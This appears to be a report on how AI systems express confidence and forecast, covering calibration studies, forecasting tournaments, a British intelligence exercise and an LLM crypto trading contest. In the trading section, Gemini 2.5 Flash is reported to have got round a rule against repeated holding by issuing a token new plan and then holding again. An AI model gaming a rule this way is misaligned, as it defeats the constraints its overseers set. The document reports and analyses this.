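| Confidence label | Answers checked | Errors corrected | Errors left |
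|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, chosen at random | 16 | 24 |
| "Low" on 40 answers, 28 of them wrong | those 40 | 28 | 12 |
| "Low" on 40 answers at random | those 40 | 16 | 24 |
| "High" on all 100, so the user relaxes | 10, chosen at random | 4 | 36 |

The random label does no harm here because the user checks as many answers as before, but the uniformly high label does harm because it discourages checking. A label that gave "low" mostly to right answers would also do harm, because the user would check those instead of the wrong ones.

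Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. Their hedges were random, but people in the first-person group reported searching the web more often for hedged answers (34%) than for the others (23%). Villavicencio and colleagues found the dangerous drop in checking, but no clear evidence of the loss of accuracy that should follow. Accuracy was four points lower with a single score than with no score, a difference that could easily be chance in a study of that size. The clearest evidence of harm comes from the wind experiments, where uninformative labels led people towards worse choices on charts that were already calibrated.

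Readers already tend to trust chatbot answers too much when they carry no confidence label. Rathi and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on these plain answers even more than on answers that express strong certainty, so leaving out the confidence level can also mislead readers. On these results, the objection is persuasive when a chatbot states more confidence than is justified, but much weaker when it states too little. Expressing doubt still has a drawback, since people in Kim and colleagues' first-person group were less willing to use the system.

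*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions? (2025)* cites an experiment in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's decisions more accurate. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight, but designing a chatbot to overstate its confidence is risky because the exaggeration would do harm when the advice is wrong. The paper also cites research in which accurate confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI but were not enough to improve the decisions that people and the AI made together.

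People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. *Learning to Trust (2026)* reports that participants adjusted both their general trust in an AI and how strongly they responded to its confidence. This takes repeated feedback and works best when the error is consistent. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time and answers marked 70% are right 50% of the time, a user can learn to subtract 20 points. If both groups are right 60% of the time, the user can only learn to ignore the score. A user could find this out in an afternoon of quiz questions, but might wait months for enough results from forecasts.

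## AI forecasters as advisers: probabilities, reasons and conditional forecasts

Tournament organisers have put the same questions to AI systems and skilled people, and scored both once the outcomes were known. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters performed about as well as the best human ones.

### How good the forecasts are

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots answer questions about business, politics, science and other subjects without human help. On some questions, a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round the bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

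The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the Pros put at 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
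| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The near-tie is an average. In the spring round, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

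The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while the benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices.

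*Not So Fast*, a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable with time. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions in the same season. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, raises a different problem. Entrants receive the current market price with each market question, and by August no entrant had clearly beaten that price. Part of a good score on those questions may therefore come from the market price.

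The top AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. Ordinary chatbots give slightly weaker forecasts. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the top systems.

These are all accuracy scores, which can hide poor calibration. A system that gives 70% to events that happen 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.21. So does a system that gives 90% to events that happen 75% of the time, although its forecasts are 15 points too high. To judge how far to trust a system's 90% forecasts, a user needs to know how often its past 90% forecasts came true, which a leaderboard rank doesn't show.

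A forecaster can also be poorly calibrated on one subject despite a good overall score. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of open problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one. One surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, and some experts deny that there is a general problem. But repeated errors in the same direction would be a good reason to label forecasts about AI "low confidence", even when they come from a system that does well on other subjects.

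### Advice from a good assistant and a bad one

An accurate adviser is useful only if people use its advice sensibly. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, each person made six numerical forecasts for the end of that year. Everyone had access to a chatbot and had to consult it at least once.

Two of the three groups had GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The researchers instructed one group's model to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and giving a range around each estimate. They instructed the other group's model to be overconfident and to neglect those past frequencies. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

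On average, people with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the flawed assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between these two groups was not significant. The table shows each assistant's error when the researchers asked it directly, followed by the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are measured in units of the control group's spread of errors.

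| Question | Good assistant's own answer | Flawed assistant's own answer | People with good assistant | People with flawed assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
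| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, distorted the overall result. The hash rate is the computing power of Bitcoin's network, an enormous number, but many participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. People with the flawed assistant made this mistake less often. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, and the difference became significant. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so they call for a replication.

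Surprisingly, the flawed assistant helped even though its answers were up to 471% too high. This is probably because most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day. Some guesses will be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and advice that is 46% too high still prevents those errors.

People seem to have given the flawed assistant's figures more weight than they deserved and paid little attention to whether its certainty was justified. If they had seen through its overconfidence, their typical answer should have been no worse than the control group's. But with the Bitcoin question excluded, the error based on medians, which wild guesses hardly affect, was 0.28 for the flawed assistant's group, 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the good assistant's group. The flawed assistant apparently removed the wildest guesses but pulled typical answers in the wrong direction.

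The evidence for that is indirect. The researchers changed the assistant's confidence and its figures together, so it is unclear how people would have treated the same figures with more modest wording. Participants also answered with a single number, so they could not express doubt.

Every group in the experiment had a chatbot, so it doesn't show that people forecast better with AI than without it, though *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) describes it as showing this. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the possibility that people forecast worse with a chatbot than alone, though they think it unlikely.

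GPT-4 Turbo was also a much weaker forecaster than the systems of late 2026. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where human help improved the play of the best computers for about ten years and then stopped making a difference. If forecasting is following the same pattern, most users of a top system would do best to adopt its probability unless they have relevant information that the system lacks.

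### "Void if X" is a forecast too

An invalidation condition implies a second probability, that of the event if the condition is met. Forecasting a rate cut at "70%, void if inflation exceeds 3% in both months" makes sense only if a cut is much less probable after two such readings, as with the 28% in the first section. A probability for one event given another is a *conditional forecast*. Making such forecasts is the first item on Alexander's list of abilities that AI forecasters have yet to prove.

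About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The experts would not guess whether AI was better or worse at this than an average smart person. At least three forecasting companies (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic) already sell conditional forecasts as a feature.

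Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition usually doesn't occur. Prediction markets have to refund the bets when it doesn't, which is one reason they rarely offer such questions. In the rate-cut example, the condition has a 25% chance, so 1,600 similar forecasts would give about 400 tests of the 28% figure. By MacKay's calculation, 400 questions are enough to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is ten points off, at least for probabilities near 50%. If the condition had a 5% chance, the same test would take 8,000 forecasts. A forecaster who believes in an assumption will usually choose a condition that seems improbable, so better forecasts take longer to test.

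An overall accuracy score barely registers such errors either. Suppose a system always moves to its conditional figure when the condition occurs. If that figure is wrong, the average cost in Brier score is:

P(condition) × (error in the conditional probability)²

If a condition has a 5% chance of being met and the forecast that depends on it is off by 30 points, the error adds 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.0045 to the expected squared error. An error of just under seven points in every ordinary forecast would add the same amount. A system could therefore score as well as the Pros and still attach badly mistaken invalidation conditions to its forecasts.

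Alexander also distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues, a Democratic victory will predict a bad economy without causing it. A conditional forecast is enough for an invalidation condition, because two high inflation readings are a reason to abandon the 70% forecast whatever caused them. But a reader who can influence the condition needs a causal forecast. A government that kept inflation below 3% by freezing fuel prices for two months could not expect the chance of a rate cut to rise to 84%, because the central bank would know why the readings were low.

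One proposed way to get causal forecasts is to ask for many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but practical for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

The institute is preparing a benchmark for conditional forecasts and using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, such as whether two countries are at war, and play on as many times as they like. A condition that would almost never arise in the real world can then occur in every run. If a city falls in 300 of 1,000 runs, the true probability is close to 30%, give or take three points, so researchers can tell that a single forecast of 70% was wrong, which they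 could not tell from one real outcome.

A game is much simpler than a central bank, but Alexander argues that performance may drop by a similar amount from ordinary to conditional forecasts in both settings, even if the real world is harder to forecast. This is plausible but untested. Until results arrive, the consistency checks in the first section are the easiest way to test a conditional forecast, although a perfectly consistent system can still be wrong.

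### A live panel and the numbers it withdrew

WorldMonitor, a website that tracks world events, has a public panel of forecasts about wars, markets, shipping and other risks. Each entry has a short prediction, a probability, a time limit and a summary of where the forecast came from. Forecasts with a probability below 10% do not appear.

The panel's name, "AI Forecasts", is a little misleading. According to WorldMonitor, fixed rules calculate the percentage from signals such as counts of violent incidents, and a language model then writes the accompanying scenario. The scenario is therefore not the reasoning that produced the percentage, though a reader could easily mistake it for that. For some market and shipping forecasts, a model also extracts signals from the news for use in the calculation.

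If a prediction market covers nearly the same question, WorldMonitor blends the market's price into its forecast with a weight of 40%. A 50% forecast matched with a market at 30% becomes 42% (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30). The site tightened its definition of a match after unrelated markets, such as one on an invasion of Taiwan, had influenced forecasts about cyber threats. When it checked on 6 October 2026, no market qualified.

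Until that month, the site also published projections for one, seven and thirty days ahead. WorldMonitor's *AI Forecasts*, the documentation from July, gives the hand-set multipliers behind them. For conflict, these were 0.91, 1.00 and 0.78, so a seven-day forecast of 60% became 55% for one day and 47% for thirty days. If the forecast is that an attack will happen within the period, the thirty-day probability cannot be lower than the seven-day one, because any attack in the first seven days also falls within the first thirty.

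In its July documentation, the site warned readers to treat the projections as "bounded scenario paths", not calibrated probabilities. But the projections were percentages derived from a percentage, so most users would have read them as probabilities anyway. The site stopped publishing them after 7 October and now states in its documentation that they "are not probabilities". It still records them internally to see how they would have scored.

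WorldMonitor has also withdrawn its accuracy scores while it audits its track record. It will restore them when the record covers at least 30 separate forecasts, including at least five that came true and five that didn't. Until then, it tells readers to treat a percentage as "the estimate of the signal rules, not as proven odds". This is unusually frank, and more useful than a confidence label such as "medium". But 30 forecasts is a low minimum, because if 15 of them came true, the real rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

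The site publishes each forecast with the rule that will decide it, and keeps the original if it later corrects the rule. After the deadline, it marks the forecast as "yes", "no" or "void". "Void" means that nobody could check the outcome fairly, for example because a data feed failed. It doesn't mean that an invalidation condition was met, since the standard entry doesn't include one.

### What the builders worry about

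Builders of forecasting bots have trouble judging their own systems. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed 15 people whose bots had recently won prizes in an AI forecasting tournament. Most of the doubts these builders raised were about things that a displayed probability would not reveal.

Builders mainly struggled to tell whether a change had improved a bot. One tested on 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy". Another used between 30 and 100 past questions, at about a dollar each, and still found the results noisy. Past questions also leak their answers, even when builders restrict a bot to old articles, because publishers sometimes edit those articles later and even a small correction can hint at what happened.

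Bots also fail without visible signs. In one case, a formatting error put the wrong text into a bot's instructions, and the bot kept producing forecasts that looked normal but were probably much worse. Another bot misread a page in a foreign language. Builders mostly looked closely at forecasts that seemed odd, so a wrong forecast that looked reasonable could escape notice. A confidence level based only on the model's own certainty would not reflect such faults. A note that the search had failed, or that the bot had found only one source, would be more informative.

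The bots cannot get some useful information, such as data in an interactive chart that a person has to click through or on a shop's website that blocks automated visitors. A user who has seen such data has a good reason to depart from the bot's forecast.

One builder's bot made eight forecasts for each question, rated its confidence in each, and averaged them with more weight on the confident ones. The ratings bunched between 50 and 80, so the builder subtracted a constant to bring the lowest down to 15. If the ratings ran from 50 to 80, subtracting 35 would have raised the weight of the most confident forecast from 1.6 times to 3 times that of the least confident. The extra weight is justified only if the confident forecasts are better. The bot was among the less competitive in the group, as was another that combined 54 predictions for each question. The maker of one of the best bots said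 that fancy additions usually made it worse.

That builder put the effort into research instead. One question depended on how many cities a particular website listed. The bot counted 29 dots in an image of the site, found that the page dated from 2022, and looked up its author, who had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped. It gave a 90% chance that the number would still be 29, and the builder said the question "went very well". A reader who saw those reasons could check each one and would know to watch for any new edit to the page, which would undermine the forecast.

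## Senior officials given AI-derived intelligence: a British exercise

Checking the reasons behind a forecast takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and senior officials are often short of both. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of what these officials need when an intelligence assessment draws on AI. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) carried it out for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, and published it as *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*.

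Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from a range of departments and agencies discussed an imaginary election security crisis. The officials read assessments that supposedly relied on a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier didn't exist, but the researchers made its outputs technically plausible.

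### What the officials wanted

According to Hughes and colleagues, the officials examined the AI-derived findings much more closely than they usually examine intelligence. This is the researchers' impression rather than a measurement, because the exercise had no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source. The researchers also acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know they are being watched, and an official in front of colleagues has good reason to look careful.

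Whatever their technical knowledge, the officials wanted strong assurance that the system worked and that nobody had compromised it. Several favoured a formal scheme for approving models. All were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they could understand, such as open reporting or secret intelligence.

The request for corroboration makes sense even if the classifier is good. Suppose it checks 10,000 social media accounts, 100 of which belong to a foreign influence campaign. It flags 90% of the campaign's accounts and 5% of the rest. A second, independent source supports 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones.

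| | Hostile | Harmless | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged and supported by the second source | 72 | about 50 | 59% |

This classifier sorts 95% of accounts correctly, yet most of those it flags are harmless, because harmless accounts are so much more common. An official who hears "95% accurate" could easily act against the wrong people. The second source makes a large difference, but only if it is independent, because a report that drew on the same flags would add nothing.

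The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew more led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Participants considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. An interviewee in the earlier part of the study set a stricter standard, saying that a report has gone wrong if it requires any skill or interpretation from the reader.

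### Events and causes

The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes. They saw its findings as a good reason to start an investigation, but not as enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

Hughes and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is easy to defend. An official can look at the posts to check a claim that 400 accounts posted the same message last night. A claim that those posts lowered turnout depends on what turnout would have been without them, which no one can observe. A classifier also learns which things tend to occur together, which doesn't establish that one causes another.

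*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, makes a similar division between the basic questions of analysis ("who, what, when, and where") and the more advanced ones ("why, how, and what next"). Pfaff also argues that AI cannot think, and points out that if you ask a language model whether it can generate new knowledge, the answer will be no. That is poor evidence, since a model's description of itself may be wrong.

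The officials' standard is hard for forecasts to meet. Most forecasts rest on causal claims. The rate-cut forecast, for example, assumes that lower inflation will lead the bank to cut. No second source can confirm the predicted event either, because it has not happened yet. A long record of scored forecasts could partly replace corroboration, because a system can be well calibrated even if its explanations are wrong. But some participants in the study pointed out that a model for one very specific purpose may have no such record.

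An invalidation condition helps here because it turns part of a causal argument into observable events. An official who doubts an AI system's account of why the bank will cut rates may still trust it to detect two inflation figures above 3%. The exercise didn't test this, and it used a classifier instead of a forecasting system, so applying its results to forecasts is partly guesswork.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. They may well be right, but familiarity is a bad reason to ask for less, because people can also get used to an unreliable system.

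### A judgement in front, the limits behind

Hughes and colleagues propose a display with two layers. All readers would get a judgement in language non-specialists can follow. Readers with more technical knowledge could ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex.

To produce the first layer, analysts would reduce error rates and information about the training data to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. They would then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would influence both the probability word and the confidence statement in the finished report.

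Using one rating for both purposes risks counting the same weakness twice. In the invented example, the false flags have already reduced the probability to 15%, so they are not a reason to lower the confidence level too. Doubt about whether a classifier trained on the last election will work at the next one is a separate weakness that belongs in the confidence statement.

Participants mostly thought that a report need only say that AI was used, since the analyst who signs it has already taken the model's limits into account. Where AI played a minor part, such as checking a source, even that might be unnecessary. One interview suggested that detailed information about a tool could lead officials to give the tool too much weight.

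One objection to the second layer is that few people will read it. In the exercise, only a minority of the officials asked for technical details such as how the models were trained or how they had performed before. Budescu's volunteers misread the climate panel's terms even with the guidelines available, and ministers have less time. An official who reads only the first layer depends entirely on the analyst's decision about what to leave out.

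This is a good reason to choose carefully what goes in the first layer, but not to abandon the layers, because a report that put everything up front would be unreadable. A reasonable rule is that a limitation belongs in the first layer if knowing it could change the decision. For example, the first layer should say that most of the accounts flagged by the system are harmless, but it usually doesn't need to name the training dataset. It should also include the invalidation condition, such as "void if the platform traces these accounts to a domestic advertising firm". Hughes and colleagues don't propose such a condition, but they note that an error in the AI's output may invalidate an assessment that depends on it.

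### Briefings and approved systems

Hughes and colleagues also propose short, optional briefings in which experts cover the main technical limits and the confidence ratings immediately before the most serious decisions. They would also offer officials and their staff basic training in AI. As evidence of the need, they cite testimony to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts.

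A briefing should convey some of what readers miss in an annex, because an expert can answer questions and notice confusion. But if it is optional, the people who most need it may not attend. A briefing just before the meeting may also be too late, because an official who learns then that the classifier has no independent corroboration can't obtain any before deciding, unless the decision can wait.

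The study's other remedy is a formal accreditation programme that would set minimum standards for AI systems. Each agency would then test whether a system suits a particular problem. The agency's test matters more, because a classifier can pass a general test and still fail on an unfamiliar election. Approval would also need regular renewal. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from the data they were trained on.

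Accreditation can also make people trust a system more than they should. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, cite research in which certificates made novices trust AI more but could make experts trust it less, if the experts saw the certificates as marketing. If a certificate included the system's error rate on recent cases, both groups would have evidence for judging how far to trust it.

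### What British guidance now asks

Hughes and colleagues recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts, publish standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling readers about its use. PHIA published two documents on analytic standards and uncertainty on 24 March 2025, eleven months after the study. Neither mentions AI, though the agencies may have internal rules that they don't publish.

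PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) come close to requiring an invalidation condition. Judgements must be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, and analysts should be able to think of information or events that would contradict their hypothesis. The standards include no instruction to list those events in the report, so a reader may never see them. Analysts should identify indicators that would change their level of uncertainty, but only "where appropriate".

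The other document, PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), says that a confidence rating reflects the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A written statement beside the rating explains the sources of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how analysts could reduce it. The rating can also indicate how likely a judgement is to change. Officials can use these details to judge whether waiting might help, which makes them much more useful than an unexplained "moderate".

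PHIA tells analysts to use probability words instead of figures, on the grounds that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data and a figure would look too precise. That reasoning is weaker for a classifier with measured error rates. In the invented example, the second source moves a flagged account from "highly unlikely" (about 10–20%) to "likely" (about 55–75%) on the British scale. Printing 15% and 59% would be clearer, provided the error rates are sound.

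### American standards for AI-written analysis

American proposals start from Directive 203's standards for human analysts. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted the directive's nine tradecraft standards into a scorecard for AI systems, with ratings from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and illustrated it with a fictitious system.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards. The example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The tool should report that the suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, and link to the original record. If it calls the driving "evasive", it should label that as an interpretation and cite a source for it. If a later report shows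 that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. It should also offer a plausible alternative explanation and say why that explanation is less convincing.

These requirements are sensible and testable, and the last-minute change of driver is a good example of an observation that invalidates a judgement. But McMahon left out the parts of both standards that deal with indicators to keep the proposed tests simple, so a tool could pass without showing the reader what to watch for.

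McMahon also drafted an addition to the directive. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ODNI has not added this wording. Its separate directive on AI, *ICD 505*, leaves analytic bias to Directive 203.

Pfaff wants reports to distinguish AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts used. This would make errors easier to trace, but McMahon points out that analysts may not know when an earlier stage used AI. Labelling every use would also make the important ones harder to notice. The British participants' approach seems better for the finished report, with the details Pfaff wants kept in the supporting record.

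Nobody appears to have published a full test of whether language models comply with the directive. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is only a request for research. In it, an Air Force unit asks how to verify compliance when a model can give different answers to the same input and may cite sources that do not exist.

The closest published test is *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which follows the work of cybersecurity threat analysts from sorting articles to writing a report. A survey of the field, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), says that the models were adequate at judging which of 488 articles were relevant, but that none drafted reports acceptable to analysts when the reports had to work out who was behind a complex attack. This fits the British officials' instinct about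 where to trust AI, though the models were of GPT-4's generation and newer ones may do much better.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade parts of the reports for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution. None of those grades measures whether a stated confidence level was justified. Researchers would need to test that by comparing the confidence levels in many reports with what turned out to be true.

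The CIA is adopting AI without waiting for such a test. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the previous year. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human helped write it. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements and check drafts against tradecraft standards. An AI checker could easily detect a missing confidence statement, but judging whether "high confidence" is deserved is much harder, and a checker built on the same model as the drafting tool might make the same mistakes.

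John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. The British officials wanted to know how well the system worked before they relied on it, but they weren't asking for zero risk. The CIA could provide that information without slowing down much if it scored its AI-written judgements as it made them.

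### A study still waiting for results

Analysts will often see a model's uncertainty before any official does, but little research has examined how they interpret it. Dreslin and Baweja, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, published a plan in July 2025 to interview analysts at four US national laboratories. The analysts would describe how they deal with uncertainty now, then look at AI outputs that express it in different formats. They would say how they understood each format and which they preferred.

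When the plan came out, the study was still under ethical review. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

The interviews could reveal misunderstandings designers haven't thought of, such as analysts using "uncertainty" in a different sense from the engineers who built the model. The interviews can't show which format leads to better decisions, because people may prefer a display that doesn't help them. Dreslin and Baweja leave that to a later experiment, which would compare formats by their effects on trust, reliance and accuracy. Their review of earlier research suggests that the experiment should include explanations of why a system is uncertain, because people seem to benefit more from these than from being told only that it is uncertain.

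## Trading agents that must name what would void their plan

Alpha Arena, a trading contest that ran in October and November 2025, required an invalidation condition for every trade. The intelligence standards ask analysts for indicators but don't require such a condition for every judgement. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the organiser's own account of the contest, describes how six language models each traded six cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money and no human help. Two were Chinese (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1) and four were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They received prices, trading volumes and other market figures, but no news.

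The agents traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader can go *long*, which pays if the price rises, or *short*, which pays if it falls. With *leverage* of 20, each dollar of the trader's money controls $20 of bitcoin, so a 1% price move changes the value of that money by 20%.

Every two or three minutes, each model received new data and chose whether to buy, sell short, hold or close. For each new trade, it had to give a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and an exit plan. The plan had a *profit target* (a price at which to take the gain), a *stop-loss* (a price at which to accept the loss) and an invalidation condition.

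### One bitcoin trade

On the morning of 19 October, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20x leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, in an account worth about $10,300.

| Field | Claude's entry | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit target | $111,000 | gain of about $1,840 |
| Stop-loss | $106,361 | loss of about $1,030 |
| Invalidation condition | "4H RSI breaks back below 40, signaling momentum failure" | plan void |
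| Confidence | 0.72 | – |

RSI is the *relative strength index*, which measures momentum from 0 to 100 by comparing a price's recent average gains with its recent average losses. At 50 the two are equal, and at 40 the gains are two-thirds the size of the losses. "4H" means that each step in the calculation covers four hours. Claude bought when the index was at 45.4, up from 38.6 one reading earlier. Its reason for buying was that momentum had turned upwards, and a fall back below 40 would contradict that.

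Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, Claude checked the position 443 times and held it every time. Bitcoin then reached the target, and the position closed automatically.

The next four readings of the index were 49.4, 51.7, 49.9 and 58.7. It never came close to 40, so this trade doesn't show whether Claude would have closed the position at 39.

### How the condition differs from a stop-loss

A stop-loss limits the loss on a trade, whatever the cause. An invalidation condition specifies what would show that the reason for the trade no longer holds, so it can be met while the trade is still in profit.

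Another of Claude's positions shows more clearly how an invalidation condition differs from a stop-loss. Claude had bought XRP, a smaller cryptocurrency, at $2.30, with a stop-loss at about $2.19. The plan was void if "BTC breaks below 105,000", because that would confirm a deeper fall in the whole market. If bitcoin dropped to $104,000 while XRP stayed at $2.40, the plan would be void even though the trade was in profit and had not hit its stop-loss. If bad news about XRP alone sent it to $2.10, the stop-loss would close the trade without the invalidation condition being met.

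The bitcoin trade's condition was less distinct from its stop-loss, because the momentum index depends on the same price that triggers the stop-loss. A slow slide might take the index below 40 before the price reached the stop, so the condition is not redundant, but it is closer to a second stop-loss than to a test of a separate assumption.

The two also worked differently in practice. The exchange held the bitcoin stop-loss and target as standing orders and could execute them without the model. The invalidation condition was a sentence that the model had to read, compare with the data and act on. (The XRP position may have had no automatic protection either, since its record shows −1 where the bitcoin record has order numbers.)

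### What the models did with their own plans

Each model had to interpret its own plans a few minutes after writing them, with no other record of its earlier decisions except its open positions. Some models had trouble doing this. Nof1 reports that GPT-5 later questioned its own phrase "EMA20 reclaim" and was unsure how to apply it. EMA20 is an average of the last 20 prices that gives more weight to recent ones, and a price "reclaims" it by rising back above it. But the models received this average on both a three-minute and a four-hour scale. When Claude bought bitcoin, the two averages were $107,777 and $107,854, so a price of $107,800 would have reclaimed one and not the other.

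A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to "take +0.5% (4,477.47)", but a 0.5% gain would have been about 4,486. The model detected that the percentage and the price didn't match, hesitated, and kept the position instead of taking the profit.

Clear wording would not have prevented every error, because several models read price lists backwards when the newest figure came first, even though the prompt explained the order. A model that does this can check a precise condition against the oldest figure instead of the newest.

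Other models interpreted their instructions correctly but worked around them. In trial runs before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro closed positions early, against its own exit plan, more often than the others. New information could have justified these exits, and Nof1 was still investigating. One test version barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from holding a position more than three times in a row, so it issued a new trading plan as a formality and then went back to holding.

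Nof1 states that the confidence scores and exit plans "were found to improve performance" during development, but it published no figures. It introduced explicit exit plans alongside other remedies for over-trading: fewer and larger positions, leverage, and position sizes that depended on confidence. Even if results improved, it would be hard to say which change was responsible. Nof1's account does not include a fair test, which would run the same models on the same days with and without an invalidation condition.

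Spectators could read the models' plans on Nof1's website, but the contest's organisers did not measure whether people understood the conditions or made better decisions after seeing them.

### The results, and how much luck was in them

Four of the six models lost money. The balances in the table are calculated from each model's profit or loss, as given in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for the four losing models.

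| Model | Final balance from Protos | Final balance from ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
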